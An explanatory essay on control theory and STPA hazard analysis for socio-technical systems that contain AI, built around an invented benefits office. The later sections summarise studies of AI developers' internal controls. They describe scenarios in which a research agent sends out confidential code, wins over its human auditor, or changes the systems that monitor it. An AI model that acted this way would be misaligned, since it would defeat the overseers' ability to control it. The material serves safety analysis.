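# Feedback and Supervisory Control of Socio-Technical Systems That Contain AI

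## Feedback control, supervisory control and the question of transfer

Feedback control means measuring a process, comparing the measurement with a goal and acting on the difference. Engineers use it to keep the speed of engines, the course of ships and the temperature of buildings within bounds. Supervisory control adds a higher level, at which a person or a program sets goals and limits for automatic controllers, watches them and steps in when needed. Engineers developed both for machines and industrial plants.

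In a socio-technical system, people, organisations, rules and machines jointly produce the outcome of interest. Hospitals, benefits offices and online platforms are examples, and many now contain AI that sorts applications, ranks posts or drafts decisions. The AI's outputs change what staff and the public do, which in turn changes its later inputs. Because this forms a feedback loop, some researchers propose to manage it with the tools of control engineering, but others doubt that those tools are much use with people.

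### The parts of a feedback loop

A household heating system with a thermostat has all the parts of a feedback control system. The goal is the temperature the householder chooses. The sensor is a thermometer that measures the room's temperature. The controlled process, which engineers call the plant, is the room with its heating. The controller compares the reading with the goal and changes the flow of heat through the actuator, which is a valve. A disturbance is an influence on the process that the controller does not control, such as a cold night or an open window. The University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* gives much the same list and adds the control law, the rule that turns sensor readings into commands for the actuator.

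When the room is too cold, the controller adds heat, the heat changes the next temperature reading, and that reading determines the next action. The Caltech website for Åström and Murray's textbook on feedback calls such a cycle a closed loop. If the cycle is broken, the system is open loop, like a heater on a timer that runs from six to eight whatever the temperature.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Cybernetics* (1948), described the main advantage of closing the loop, which is that performance depends less on the load. A thermostat compensates for a cold night or a badly insulated wall without a model of either, because it reacts to the temperature error they cause.

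Feedback control works only if the controller's reaction suits the process. Gain is how strongly the controller reacts to a given error. Delay is the time between an action and the controller's response to its measured effect. Stability means that errors die out over time instead of growing or oscillating indefinitely. Wiener warned that a badly designed thermostat can make a house's temperature oscillate violently, and he calculated that if a loop only delays each response by a fixed time, the gain must stay below 1 for the loop to be stable. Suppose a passing draught makes a room 2 degrees too cold but ends before the correction arrives. With a gain of 0.5, the late heat makes the room 1 degree too warm, the next correction makes it half a degree too cold, and the error fades. With a gain of 1.5, the room becomes 3 degrees too warm, then 4.5 degrees too cold, and the error keeps growing.

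Observability means that the controller can infer the state that matters from the measurements it has. For example, a thermometer in the hall is poor evidence of the temperature in a bedroom behind a closed door.

### An invented benefits office

The same vocabulary also applies to an organisation. A hypothetical benefits office handles 10,000 claims a month. A model flags 600 of them as suspicious, officials review those and deny 300, and an appeal takes four months.

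| Term | In the invented benefits office |
|---|---|
| Controlled process | The claims, the people who make them and the payments that follow |
| Goal | Pay those who are entitled, refuse those who are not, with few errors of either kind |
| Sensor | Officials' findings on flagged claims, and rulings on appeals |
| Controller | The managers, who compare these results with the goal |
| Actuator | The model's threshold for flagging, and the officials who issue denials |
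| Disturbance | A factory closure that brings in hundreds of unusual claims |
| Gain | How far the managers move the threshold when appeals succeed |

The delay is at least four months. If the managers set a new threshold in January, the first rulings on it arrive in May, after officials have issued 1,200 denials. Managers who react sharply to each batch of rulings are correcting the threshold that applied four months earlier, so the office may swing between strict and lax for the same reason as the badly designed thermostat.

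Observability is also weak, because managers cannot infer the number of wrongful denials from successful appeals alone. If the office wrongly denies 40 people in a month and half of them appeal and win, the managers see 20 successful appeals. They would also see 20 if the office wrongly denied 100 people and a fifth of them appealed and won.

### Two meanings of supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the term "supervisory control" for a human role. In his strict sense, a computer runs a feedback loop by itself, while a person gives it instructions from time to time and receives its reports. The name comes from an analogy with a supervisor of staff, who gives general directions and leaves the details to others. Sheridan's supervisor plans for the automation, watches it and overrides it. A lift attendant does this on a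 very small scale when they see a late passenger and press the button that reopens the doors. In a looser sense, the term also covers a computer that only processes information for the person who acts. The invented office fits the looser sense as long as officials decide every denial. It would fit the strict sense if the model denied claims itself and an official adjusted its settings and reversed its mistakes.

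In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham treat the supervisor as a program. They study systems that change through abrupt events at irregular moments, such as a customer joining a queue, a machine breaking down or a network transmitting a packet. The program follows the sequence of events and disables those that would lead to a forbidden result, such as a second user gaining access to a resource already in use. *Supervision of Discrete-Event Systems*, a chapter in a textbook by Wonham and Cai, divides events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. In the original theory, the supervisor also cannot force an event to happen. In the invented office, such a program could hold back a denial letter until an official has opened the file, but it could not stop a claimant from appealing or make the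 official read the file carefully.

### What control engineering normally assumes

Control engineers usually start from five assumptions that all hold well enough for a thermostat, and they have methods for relaxing most of these assumptions. The question of transfer is how much of control engineering still applies to a system like the benefits office, where all five are doubtful at once.

1. Someone has agreed the goal beforehand. The householder picks 20 degrees and that settles the matter. Claimants, taxpayers and ministers have different ideas about which errors are tolerable. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, warn that control engineers increasingly make such choices themselves, largely by industry convention, as they automate access to power grids, roads and other scarce goods.
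2. The controller can measure the state, or at least estimate it. Temperature has a thermometer. Wrongful denial has only the appeals of people who know how to complain and have the stamina to do so.
3. The process obeys laws that do not react to being controlled. The physics of a room stays the same after someone installs a thermostat. Claimants who learn which answers lead to a flag may write different answers. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, accordingly treats social environments both as part of the system's state and as sources of disturbance and feedback.
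4. The actuators work. Engineers check even this. Wiener describes a railway signalman who cannot assume that the switches have obeyed his levers, since they may have frozen, and who therefore has an indicator in the signal tower for each one. Managers who instruct officials to review every flagged claim carefully have no such indicator.
5. Delays are short beside the process. A thermometer responds well before a room has cooled. In four months the rules, the labour market or the model itself may change, and the ruling that then arrives concerns an office that no longer exists in that form.

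### The case for formal control theory

The most ambitious claim for transfer comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment at every level, from computer chips to governance. The argument rests on two gaps in the field: much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which makes results hard to generalise or compare, and there is no shared account of where in a system each safeguard acts and how safeguards affect one another.

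Perrier proposes control theory to address the lack of general results, and an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers to supply the missing map. From bottom to top, the layers are physical infrastructure, system software, AI framework, model architecture, training process, behavioural output, interpretability, preference and reward, multi-agent and social dynamics, and societal impact. Each layer has its own measurements and interventions, such as temperature readings and voltage regulation for physical infrastructure, or toxicity scores and filters for behavioural output. The layers depend on one another in both directions, so a societal harm may require different training data five layers down.

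Perrier gives a worked example that links training to a model's behaviour. The state is the model's weights, the control input is the training update, and the measurement is a single score for behaviour, such as toxicity. Perrier assumes that the score is a known linear function of the weights plus random noise. A Kalman filter, which estimates a hidden state from noisy measurements, can then supply its estimate to a controller, and a standard theorem guarantees that the two together minimise the expected value of the controller's objective function. Perrier presents this as a toy model. Nobody has such a linear function for a large language model, and the guarantee does not hold without one.

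Perrier gives no equation for the societal layer. The paper lists measurements such as job displacement, inequality indices, public trust, energy use and reported incidents. The means of control are legislation, codes of conduct, public debate, and impact assessments and audits, which Perrier describes as mostly human-driven. The stated limits include the slowness of law and the difficulty of forecasting social effects. This is a sensible list of sensors and actuators, but it does not describe how, say, inequality responds to a statute. Without such a description there is no basis for choosing a gain or proving stability, so the claim that control theory extends to governance remains a proposal at this layer.

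Perrier expects critics to object that AI systems are too large and too nonlinear for control theory, and replies that the field has branches designed for uncertainty. Stochastic control works with probabilities. Robust control keeps a system stable for any disturbance up to a stated size. Model predictive control plans a short way ahead, then plans again, and uses approximate solutions. Another objection is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Perrier answers that every optimisation method has this problem, and that worst-case design can account for attempts to game the goal.

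These replies are persuasive wherever someone can state how large the uncertainty is. In the invented office, that would mean stating a limit on how much claimants, their advisers and the officials will change their behaviour when the threshold changes. Robust control requires that limit as an input and cannot derive it.

### Wiener's doubts

Wiener had faced a similar proposal in the 1940s, when the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to devote much of his energy to the social side of cybernetics. He agreed that communication binds a society together and that feedback plays an important part in it, and he thought that small, close-knit communities regulate themselves rather well. But he did not share their hope that such work could soon do much for the troubles of society at large.

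One reason was that social statistics cover too short a time under constant conditions. Wiener's example was steel-making, which was a different industry after the Bessemer process, so combining economic data from before and after the change is of little use. A long series that spans such changes only appears to provide more evidence. The invented office has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it replaces its model every six months, officials issue 1,800 denials under each version, but appeals can produce rulings on at most the first 600 before the next version arrives.

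His other reason was that social scientists live on the same scale as the people they study and change them by asking questions. "An investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the stock market," Wiener wrote. Astronomers, by contrast, cannot disturb the stars, and physicists mostly see the average behaviour of enormous numbers of particles. He concluded that social measurements would never be accurate to more than a very few decimal places, and that much would have to be left to the historian's narrative method.

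Control theorists have since conceded part of this. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks*, observe that control theory has hardly been applied to social systems, because it lacks mathematical models and tools for large groups. They expect that to change, partly because software can now analyse data from networks such as Facebook and Twitter. More data only partly answers Wiener's complaint. Ten thousand claims from one month are a good sample of that month but provide no data about a recession. Online platforms also choose what their users see while recording how they respond, so they influence the people they observe more than an anthropologist's questions could.

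Wiener's own chapter on feedback, however, offers an answer to his doubts. It shows that a stable loop performs well with imperfect knowledge of the load. A benefits office may therefore not need figures accurate to several decimal places. Its managers need to know in which direction changing a threshold moves the errors, and roughly by how much and after what delay. They also need to react gently enough for that knowledge to suffice. Wiener's doubts apply most strongly to large, confident corrections.

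Another response to the difficulty is to loosen the definition of control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) find the engineering concepts too rigid for social life, since governments and schoolteachers can be in control without the physical interventions available in a power plant. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They also report Watson and Brezovec's more radical view that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system and never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that the sceptics' own recommendation, to observe how a system operates and shape its conditions, comes very close to control in the broad sense. This seems right, but the broad definition is less useful. It leaves the meaning of "reliably" to whoever sets the goal, and it doesn't help the managers of the invented office decide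 how strongly to react to 20 successful appeals.

### What each side would have to show

Those who side with Perrier need a model of a real socio-technical loop, including the people in it, that predicts the response to an intervention within bounds stated in advance. A controller built on that model would then have to keep the outcome within limits more reliably than experienced managers do without the model. Good results in training or output filtering would not settle the question, because the people who react to an intervention are outside those layers.

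Some evidence already supports their view. Hall and colleagues name three methods that operators have used at scale: proportional fairness in sharing internet capacity, fair scheduling in mobile-phone base stations, and the allocation of slots in air traffic. All three divide a scarce resource among competing users. They are also easy cases by the standard of the five assumptions, because each design serves one mandate fixed beforehand, the operator can count what it allocates, and users cannot easily get the service another way.

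To support Wiener's view, one would need cases in which people's responses change faster than anyone can estimate them, or in which measuring and intervening disturb the process by more than the error its managers can tolerate. Poor social data are not enough, because feedback exists to cope with imperfect knowledge. In the invented office, the managers could test this by lowering the threshold by the same small step several times, waiting four months for the appeals each time. The results would support Wiener's view if the effect varied so much between trials, even in direction, that no cautious rule for choosing the next step did better than leaving the threshold alone.

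## Mapping who controls what

To judge how strongly to react to an error, managers first need to know who else acts on the same process and what each of them can see. Safety engineers record this in a control structure, a map of the controllers in a system, the actions each can take and the feedback each receives. The best-known way to draw and use such a map comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is her account of why accidents happen. She and her colleague John Thomas teach a method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) for finding possible accidents in advance.

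### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers who use older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into components, estimate how likely each one is to fail and combine the estimates. In a typical chain of events, moisture corrodes a tank, the weakened metal bursts under pressure and the fragments injure someone. Thicker metal or a barrier around the tank would break the chain.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that analyzing a system's components separately works only if they behave the same way alone as they do together, no feedback loops connect them, and their failures are random enough to have a probability. These assumptions are close enough to true for tanks and valves. They fit software poorly because a program with a faulty instruction goes wrong every time the same circumstances arise, and they fit people poorly because people react to one another.

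One of their examples is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose sensors, software and engines all did what their designers had specified. The spacecraft was to slow its descent with engines and switch them off when sensitive sensors on its legs detected touchdown. Those sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could expect this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software was running earlier than planned, to spread the load on the processor, so it treated the false signals as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

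In a lecture, Thomas (2024) traces a crash of this kind through the control loop. The controller receives a touchdown signal in mid-air, incorrectly registers the craft as landed, and disables the thrusters. The error is in the controller's process model, which is its representation of how the controlled process behaves and what state it is in. People also have process models, which can be just as wrong.

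A more everyday case comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars were disabled, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson concludes that safety belongs to the system as a whole and that accidents happen when nobody enforces the limits on its behaviour. A broken part is one of several possible reasons for this. Her notion of control includes regulation, insurance, the courts and workplace culture, so the method suits organisations as well as aircraft. In the invented benefits office, the model could flag claims as specified, the officials could follow their manual and the tribunal could rule on time. Entitled people could still go unpaid because nobody with power over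 the threshold learned of the problem soon enough.

### From losses to a map

Suppose the invented office has automated further. The model now issues the 300 denials a month that officials used to issue, and officials handle only the other 300 flagged claims. The managers keep one emergency power, which is to suspend automatic denials. If they use it, officials must decide all 600 flagged claims.

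An STPA analyst begins by asking the people with a stake in the system which losses they refuse to accept. The invented office might name two:

- L1: People who are entitled to benefits lose income they need to live on.
- L2: Public money goes to people who are not entitled to it.

The analyst then lists hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the difference with a nuclear plant, whose designers cannot control the wind or the position of the nearest city but can control whether radioactive material escapes. In the same way, the office cannot control whether a claimant has savings, but it can control whether it denies a valid claim. It has three hazards:

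- H1: The office denies claims that meet the rules (leads to L1).
- H2: Claims wait undecided beyond the legal time limit (leads to L1).
- H3: The office pays claims that do not meet the rules (leads to L2).

"The model makes an error" does not belong on this list because it is only one possible cause of H1, and an analyst who lists it may overlook the others. The analyst negates each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the office must not deny claims that meet the rules". The analyst also adds a constraint for when prevention fails, requiring the office to detect any denials of valid claims and restore the payments.

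The next step is to map who controls what. Engineers usually draw this map as a diagram with authority decreasing from top to bottom, but a table holds the same information.

| Controller in the invented office | Acts on | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Managers | Sets budget and targets | Monthly totals |
| Appeals tribunal | Managers | Orders payment of a denied claim | The cases that claimants bring |
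| Managers | Model and officials | Set the flagging threshold, assign staff, suspend or resume automatic denials | Monthly counts of flags and denials; appeal rulings after four months |
| Officials | Flagged claims | Approve or deny | The claimant's file |
| Model | All claims | Flags and denies | The data on the claim form |

Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the map can be enough to reveal a flaw. Common flaws are a controller without the feedback it needs, feedback that goes to someone with no power to act on it, and two controllers who can give conflicting orders. The invented office has the first two. Neither the model nor the officials receive feedback on what happens to a person after a denial. Staff who answer the phones hear from denied claimants within days, but they control nothing and have no regular channel to the managers, so they do not appear in the table.

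To find out what feedback a controller needs, the analyst works backwards from its responsibilities. An aircraft's brake controller must release and reapply the brakes in a skid, and to detect a skid it needs the speed of the wheels. The managers must suspend automatic denials when the model is denying entitled people, so they need to know how many denials are wrong, which they cannot learn from appeal rulings alone.

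Leveson and Thomas insist that an entry in the map means only that someone has a channel for giving an order, not that anyone obeys. They add that disobedience is sometimes safer, as when a pilot avoids a collision by disregarding an instruction from air traffic control. They also stress that a control structure is not a simulation. It contains no equations, so the managers cannot use it to work out how far to move the threshold or whether the office will swing between strict and lax. Because the method needs no equations, it can cover ministries and tribunals, for which Perrier's formal programme has none either.

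### One control action, worked through

With the map in hand, the analyst takes each control action and asks in what circumstances it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas allow four possibilities:

- The controller does not give the action.
- The controller gives it when it should not.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.

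The circumstances are essential because "the managers suspend automatic denials" is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. The description of the circumstances must state what is actually true and leave out what the controller believes, since the last step covers mistaken beliefs.

In that step the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe action could happen. The cause may be how the controller decides or the feedback it receives. A correct order may also fail to take effect because something goes wrong before it reaches the process or because the process does not respond as expected. The next table gives one scenario for each kind of unsafe action involving "suspend automatic denials".

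| Kind | Unsafe control action by the managers (invented office) | Hazard | Loss scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | They do not suspend automatic denials while the model is denying entitled people | H1 | The model wrongly denies 100 people a month, but only 20 appeal and win. The managers see 20 and consider the model accurate. |
| Wrongly given | They suspend automatic denials when the model's denials are sound and too few officials remain to decide 600 claims | H2 | A newspaper reports one shocking case, and the managers take it for a typical one. |
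| Wrong time or order | They suspend automatic denials months after wrongful denials began | H1 | A faulty update goes live in January. The first rulings on it arrive in May, after 1,200 denials. |
| Wrong duration | They lift the suspension before anyone has corrected the model | H1 | Undecided claims pile up, the ministry presses for its target, and the managers assume that the supplier has fixed the fault. |

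The table leaves out some variants. The managers could suspend denials before assigning officials to the extra 300 claims, when they should assign the officials first. They could also continue the suspension long after the repair, so that claims wait for no reason.

It also leaves out the cases in which the managers do everything right. Suppose they suspend automatic denials within a week. Letters already sent to the printing contractor still go out. Officials now decide all 600 claims, but each file opens with the model's recommendation, and busy officials follow it, so the same people are still denied. No part of the office has failed, and someone who checked only whether the order went out would find nothing wrong.

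Each scenario points to a requirement. The managers need officials to recheck a sample of denied claims from scratch, because appeals cannot identify the 80 people who never won one. They also need a way for the telephone staff to report to them. An order to suspend has to reach the printing contractor, and it has to include removing the model's recommendation from the file. Someone has to test the model before the managers lift the suspension.

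*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies the method to real public services of this kind. It maps government algorithms using algorithm registers, which public bodies publish to list the algorithms they use. In one scenario, which closely resembles the "not given" row, someone fails to act, the system's reasoning is opaque, staff trust the automation too much, the model makes an error, and a citizen loses eligibility for benefits.

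### What analysts have found in AI systems

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tested the method against a safety case that Korbak and colleagues had sketched without it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and this one covered an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, which might send confidential code outside. For the same scenario, Mylius listed 14 entities, six losses and 18 hazards, and worked out loss scenarios for four unsafe control actions.

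The analysis identified causes that the sketch had not made explicit, many of them in the organisation around the model. In one scenario, the responsible team detects an attempt to remove data but delays the shutdown because of commercial pressure, and the security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, the agent wins over the human auditor who is supposed to check its work. In a third, a safety command fails because of a software bug, and nobody can check whether it worked, as Wiener's railway signalman can with his indicators.

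The comparison's setup somewhat favours STPA, because Korbak and colleagues never meant their sketch to be exhaustive and Mylius could read it before starting. Mylius also concedes that other systematic methods might find the same causes, so the study supports working through every control action systematically more than it supports STPA in particular. Its most useful result is that it found causes outside the model, such as security staff lacking authority, which no test of the model alone could have shown.

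Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, set out to save later analysts some of this work. Loss of control, in the broad sense they use, means that people can no longer keep a system that contains AI within its safety limits. They went round a simple loop, in which people supervise a process that contains an AI system, and collected the ways in which advanced AI could undermine each part:

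- The controllers' decisions: safety limits are missing or out of date, the authorities relax them after a quiet period, or people see that they should act but have come to depend on the system too much to do so.
- The controllers' process model: they overestimate or underestimate what the AI can do, tests before deployment give a misleading picture, or conditions change without anyone noticing.
- The controlled process: the AI pursues only some of the intended goals, ranks them differently or has other goals altogether.
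- The channels between them: orders or feedback arrive late, arrive distorted or do not arrive.

Barrett and colleagues also discuss Leveson's point that control often decays long before an accident. Organisations grow complacent because nothing has gone wrong, and process models go out of date. Eventually some event exposes several weaknesses at once, and investigators who address only that event leave the weaknesses in place. This could easily happen in the invented office. After a quiet year, it might move the officials who used to review flagged claims to other work. The managers would still have the power to suspend automatic denials, but using it would then leave hundreds of claims undecided. Barrett and colleagues propose regular audits and a check on the controls whenever the system changes.

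To try out their list, they invented an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to watch chat groups for bomb threats. The supervisors in this example sample both flagged and unflagged conversations, because the flagged ones alone would not reveal threats the agent missed. The team found the list straightforward to apply, but they had written both the list and the example, so an outsider may find it harder. They also covered only one loop, and only while the system is in operation. They left out layers of management and regulation, including the example's own ministry and tribunal, as well as several AI agents working together and AI that advises the controller.

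### A generic AI developer, reconstructed from public documents

The most detailed application so far concerns the companies that build the most capable models. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a typical developer that lets an AI coding agent work on the company's own software. They chose this setting because such an agent may be able to change the systems that train, test and monitor it.

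The study examined a generic developer rather than any one company. Its description of that developer combines the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with published risk reports, California's law on frontier AI (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act. The description assumes that safeguards are in place, including automated monitoring, human review of code and restricted environments for the agent. The study used three methods to identify what could still go wrong.

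STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is a method related to STPA for analysing systems that exist only as a written concept. The analyst checks whether every control loop in the document is complete, whether someone holds each responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate. Carlucci and colleagues first built the map from the frameworks and laws alone, and recorded a gap where these left something out. They then compared the resulting requirements with research, whistleblowers' accounts and press investigations, and marked each requirement as met, violated or unknown.

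The map had 21 rows, each with a controller, an action, a process and a feedback channel. It yielded about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents describe monitoring and technical enforcement in some detail but are much thinner on who governs them. Four control actions have no named controller:

- maintaining the policy on which internal resources the model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use
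- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model's work when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

SB 53 requires developers to assess risks and report incidents, so outsiders could reasonably expect to find out who does this.

The documents describe what the automatic safeguards (access controls and restricted environments) enforce, but not who writes the rules or keeps them up to date. Reviewers examine each code change separately, so a long series of small exceptions could weaken the safeguards without anyone assessing their combined effect.

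Carlucci and colleagues also found that authority was distributed unevenly. The documents name an executive who may allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, which widens deployment, but they name nobody with matching authority to narrow it. The team's table softens this finding a little, because the same executive makes general decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. But the documents name nobody who can pull back a model already in use when something seems wrong. An office would have the same gap if its rules specified who may lower the flagging threshold but not who may suspend automatic denials.

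For the STPA, the team drew a much smaller map with three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the agent. From seven control actions, they derived about 250 loss scenarios, which they condensed to roughly 30 types. In some, the order to stop an agent is correct but comes too late. In others, each controller assumes that another is dealing with the problem. In one type, the safety team overreacts to an earlier incident and creates the opposite error, as the badly designed thermostat does.

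FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel devised, starts from a different suspicion. The analyst assumes that everyone does their job acceptably and asks whether ordinary variations in several jobs could still add up to a hazard. Carlucci and colleagues described four patterns:

- Drift: exceptions accumulate, staff remove alerts that never find anything, and reviewers face more code in the same hours. All the safeguards weaken together because they respond to the same pressures.
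- A change of model: a new model arrives overnight, while the monitoring still suits the old one.
- Saturation: code that the agent wrote becomes part of the standard against which people judge its later code.
- Anchoring: reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they tend to check whether the code fits the explanation and do not form a view of their own.

Saturation is strictly a feedback loop, because the agent's output returns as its input and also changes the standard of comparison. Anchoring happened in the invented office when officials opened a file and saw the model's recommendation. Neither pattern requires an agent that intends harm. FRAM would not suit such an agent, because it assumes that everyone is doing their best. The team also had to set aside FRAM's assumption that technology varies little, which is untrue of AI agents. They dropped two other patterns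 that turned out to be unrealistic or ordinary software problems, which is a small sign that the method does not confirm every worry.

### How far to trust the map

Two careful analysts can draw different maps of the same system. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this and regard it as normal for methods of this kind, which are meant to make judgements open to inspection. Their study and Mylius's both examine an AI agent inside the company that built it, yet Mylius listed 18 hazards and Carlucci and colleagues listed eight. Part of the difference comes from their aims, since Mylius concentrated on stolen data and the other team wanted a broad view. Neither study had a second team repeat the analysis, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from the analysts themselves.

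Leveson and Thomas reply that mistakes about who controls whom rarely matter much, because an analyst who mislabels an order as feedback will find the same problem later, when searching for missing feedback. This is a fair answer for mislabelled arrows, but not for omissions. In STPA, every unsafe action must trace back to a loss listed at the start of the analysis. If the managers of the invented office made that list by themselves and included only wasted public money, wrongful denials would never enter the analysis.

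Involving more people in the mapping is a partial remedy. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, the researchers asked participants to help only with the map, because the full method is complex, and then used their contributions in a complete analysis. The map is a sensible place to involve them because a claimant or a telephone operator can spot a missing channel without training in hazard analysis.

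None of these methods can guarantee that an analyst has found everything. Leveson and Thomas call their four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete", but the claim covers only the ways a given action can go wrong. The analyst may still have left a controller off the map or overlooked a circumstance. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal way to write loss scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. That should reduce omissions, but Barrett and colleagues know of no technique, including STPA, that can rule them out. An STPA table is therefore good evidence that the dangers it lists deserve attention, but weak evidence that the list is complete.

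STPA is a worst-case method, so it also doesn't show which dangers are likely. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings because the public record contains no data on frequency. Someone inside the organisation has to rank them, and the invented office would probably address its four-month blind spot before the newspaper.

A thorough analysis takes time, and critics call the method slow and bureaucratic. Mylius points to a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented. The trial took modest effort, though Thomas co-wrote the report on it, so it is not independent evidence. Language models could reduce the effort further. Carlucci and colleagues used one to draft loss scenarios and another to group them, and they warn that this may have skewed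 which scenarios they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats such a tool as a system with its own hazards, such as releasing a report while errors remain unresolved, or mixing results from different versions of a model without disclosing it. An organisation that automates its hazard analysis therefore needs to include the tool on its map as another controller.

The findings about AI developers are also limited because they rely on public documents, which describe the published structure and not the practice. A company may have someone who can pause a model within minutes and not have said so. Carlucci and colleagues accept this, and ask developers either to name the missing controllers or to explain why the structure works without them. Equally, a controller who exists on paper may lack time, information or real authority. Relying on documents limits FRAM most, because Hollnagel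 designed it for work that the analyst can observe.

Carlucci and colleagues therefore want regulators to ask for operating figures as well as descriptions. The public would get summaries, and an auditor would get the full data under confidentiality. They suggest figures such as the number and age of exceptions to the rules, and the amount of agent-written code compared with the capacity of its reviewers. In the invented office, an auditor could ask how many officials are free to take on the extra 300 claims this month. If none are, the managers can't in practice suspend automatic denials, even though the map shows that they have the power to.

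## Setting the goal and the limits

A control structure shows who can give orders to whom, but not what the orders should achieve. The managers of the invented benefits office need a definite goal, even though claimants, taxpayers and ministers disagree about what it should be. Without one, the managers cannot tell an error from an acceptable result.

### Targets, limits and quantities to maximise

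A target is a value to reach and hold, such as a room temperature of 20 degrees. A limit is a value not to cross, such as the highest safe pressure in a boiler. A goal can also be to maximise or minimise a quantity, such as the cost of fuel. Engineers often combine these forms, for example by minimising fuel costs while keeping the room within 2 degrees of 20.

The form of the goal affects what people do. Suppose the ministry wants the invented office to stop paying invalid claims. If it sets a target of 300 denials a month and fewer than 300 invalid claims arrive, the managers can meet the target only by denying valid claims. If it sets a limit of 20 wrongful denials a month, the managers must act when there are 25, but the limit gives them no reason to reduce the number from 20 to 10. If it tells them to maximise savings, they never reach a point where they have saved enough.

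Designers who want to maximise something and still protect people can penalise harm or forbid it. *The Social Responsibility Stack* includes both methods. The first adds a penalty to the model's training objective for each breach of a limit, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the breach. The second returns the model to the permitted range whenever it moves outside. In the invented office, suppose a stricter rule saves £50,000 a month and wrongly denies 40 more people. If each wrongful denial counts as a £1,000 loss, the rule still shows a net gain of £10,000. A limit of 20 wrongful denials would exclude the rule however much it saved. But a limit also has to be attainable, and the office could guarantee zero wrongful denials only by denying nobody.

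### Goal-setting as part of control

Engineering definitions of control usually take the desired output as given. Chin and colleagues propose a broader definition that includes choosing the goal: control is setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. This excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and outcomes achieved by luck, such as a lottery win.

Chin and colleagues widen the engineering definition to cover social life, and also because of how people discuss AI. Most writers on "loss of control" mean that people can no longer restrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues are more concerned with whether people can still get what they need, such as a reliable food supply. People can lose that ability without any AI gaining control, for instance if courts receive more fabricated evidence than they can examine.

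They name four conditions for being in control:

1. Someone can set goals, and can change them when they prove unattainable or stop serving their purpose.
2. A loop of sensing, deciding and intervening works.
3. The system has enough variety of response to cope with the disturbances it meets, which cyberneticists call requisite variety.
4. The goals of the parts fit the goals of the whole, and fit one another where their work overlaps.

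A good thermostat with a strong enough heater meets the second and third conditions, and the householder meets the first. The invented office is most likely to fail the fourth. If the ministry wants entitled people to receive their money but judges managers by the number of denials, managers who meet their target may defeat the ministry's purpose. The real cases of misaligned goals that Chin and colleagues list include AI that wrongly flagged benefits applicants in the Netherlands for fraud.

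It can be hard to meet all four conditions at once. A delivery company that gives drivers more discretion can cope with more surprises, but it also gives them more room to pursue their own aims. Similarly, a strict manual in the invented office keeps officials' decisions consistent but may stop them from approving a valid but unusual claim.

The wider definition is useful because it counts an unchangeable goal as a failure of control. If parliament changes the rules on entitlement and an office still meets last year's target perfectly, its feedback loop works but it is pursuing the wrong goal. But the definition doesn't settle whose goals should count. Chin and colleagues accept that one group may be in control where another is not, so a ministry could be fully in control of an office that claimants cannot influence.

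### Reopening a goal

In *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, the management scholar Chris Argyris (1991) uses a thermostat to explain the difference between pursuing a goal and questioning it. He says a thermostat that turns on the heat below 68 degrees Fahrenheit performs single-loop learning. One that could ask "Why am I set at 68 degrees?" and look for a more economical setting would perform double-loop learning. In the invented office, managers use single-loop learning when they adjust the model's threshold to meet a target for denials. They use double-loop learning when they ask whether denials are the right thing to count.

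Argyris studied management consultants for 15 years and found that skilled professionals were often good at the first kind of learning and bad at the second. In one meeting, a manager spent about three hours discussing his own mistakes on a project and then asked his team about theirs. The team went on blaming the client and its managers. Argyris observed consultants, not officials, but his findings are a reason to doubt that the people who run a loop will reconsider its goal unprompted. Someone outside the loop probably needs the right to make them reconsider it.

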